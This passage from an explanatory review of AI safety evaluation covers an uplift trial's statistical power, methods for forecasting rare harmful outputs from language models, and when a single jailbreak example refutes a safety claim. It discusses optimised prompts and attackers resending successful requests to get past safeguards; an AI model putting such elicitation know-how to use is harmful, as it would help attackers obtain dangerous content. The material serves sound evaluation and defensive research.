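Other results point towards some benefit. A statistical model fitted after the trial, using pooled data from all five tasks, estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so anything from a reduction of a quarter to well over a doubling is plausible. People with language models succeeded more often at cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, p = 0.059). They were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps within a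 task build on each other. Hong and colleagues conclude that language models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This fairly describes the estimates, but the intervals allow for a substantial increase.

The main problem was that few people succeeded. The trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds at the success rate seen without language models. If the models made no difference, a trial would need about 220 people per group to have 80% power to exclude a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. A future trial could use an earlier step as its primary endpoint, since more people would reach it, though that step would be further from the harm of concern.

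Advice differs on which error such trials should guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power at the usual 0.05 significance level, because they consider missing a danger worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level at 0.005 for novel causal claims. A trial with 80% power at 0.05 has about 50% power at 0.005, so the stricter level would make a dangerous improvement easier to miss.

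The trial also tested only models available in mid-2025, used by novices with four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to appear in any practical number of test runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of deployment also can't reliably measure events that are rare enough.

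Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request by measuring its probability of producing the harmful output. A model may refuse two requests every time anybody tries them, although one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the other 1 in a million. The forecast has four steps:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p of the harmful output, either from the probabilities that the model assigns to words or by sampling many answers.
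2. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in deployment.

The line is straight if each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the riskiest request's chance of getting a harmful answer. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 requests. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. It should then fall to 2.25 for 10,000 requests and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would therefore have about a 1 in 50 chance, even though no request in the test had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance.

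Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude models and requests about 19 dangerous substances to test a method for forecasting rare harmful outputs. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output from any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

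The method assumes that deployment requests come from the same population as the test requests and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. It also depends on only ten data points. The researchers tested extrapolation across at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion would go well beyond their evidence.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) later examined these assumptions. The line stays straight only for some distributions of scores, and not for a bell curve. The test set must also include the kinds of request that will score highest in deployment. If a dangerous kind makes up one request in 5,000, there is an 82% chance that a test of 1,000 contains none, while 100,000 deployment requests will contain about 20. The paper found that, on natural prompts, the highest deployment scores lay above the fitted line, so the forecast was too low.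 A developer should therefore act on a forecast that exceeds its limit, but shouldn't treat a forecast below the limit as proof of safety.

Newer methods try to measure small probabilities instead of extrapolating to them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes such a method for harmful outputs. Another approach splits a rare event into stages. If one sample in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, evaluators can use six stages to measure a one-in-a-million probability with thousands of samples instead of millions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also proposes a way to score such methods. The scoring can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work.

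### When one example is enough

All this arithmetic can seem beside the point once somebody has got a model to write working instructions for a weapon. On this view, a single confirmed catastrophic example settles the decision, and asking for a rate only delays it. Whether that is right depends on the claim:

| Claim | Does one confirmed example refute it? |
|---|---|
| The model can't do this | Yes |
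| The safeguards always prevent this | Yes |
| The model does this less than once in 10,000 runs | No |
| The new model does this less often than its predecessor | No |
| The model gives attackers no help beyond a web search | Only if they couldn't have done it without the model |

One failure in 30,000 random runs is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 1.2 million and 1 in 5,400. But if an attacker can resend the request that caused the failure, the rate over random requests matters much less than how often that request succeeds. The developer should run that request many times to estimate its success rate.

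An example of dangerous behaviour should count as confirmed only after an expert has checked that the instructions would work and somebody has repeated the result on the version that users will get, with its safeguards on. The method used to find the example also affects how much weight it deserves. Jones and colleagues point out that optimising prompts can uncover behaviour too rare to come up in practice. Such an example may deserve little weight if the concern is accidental harm to ordinary users, but it deserves a great deal if the concern is a skilled attacker with the same optimisation software.

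If a single example of a dangerous behaviour blocks a release, the developer has an incentive not to look for one, so outsiders should do at least part of the searching. If every model fails under enough pressure, a single example doesn't help anyone choose between models, and evaluators should instead compare how much effort it takes to make each one fail.
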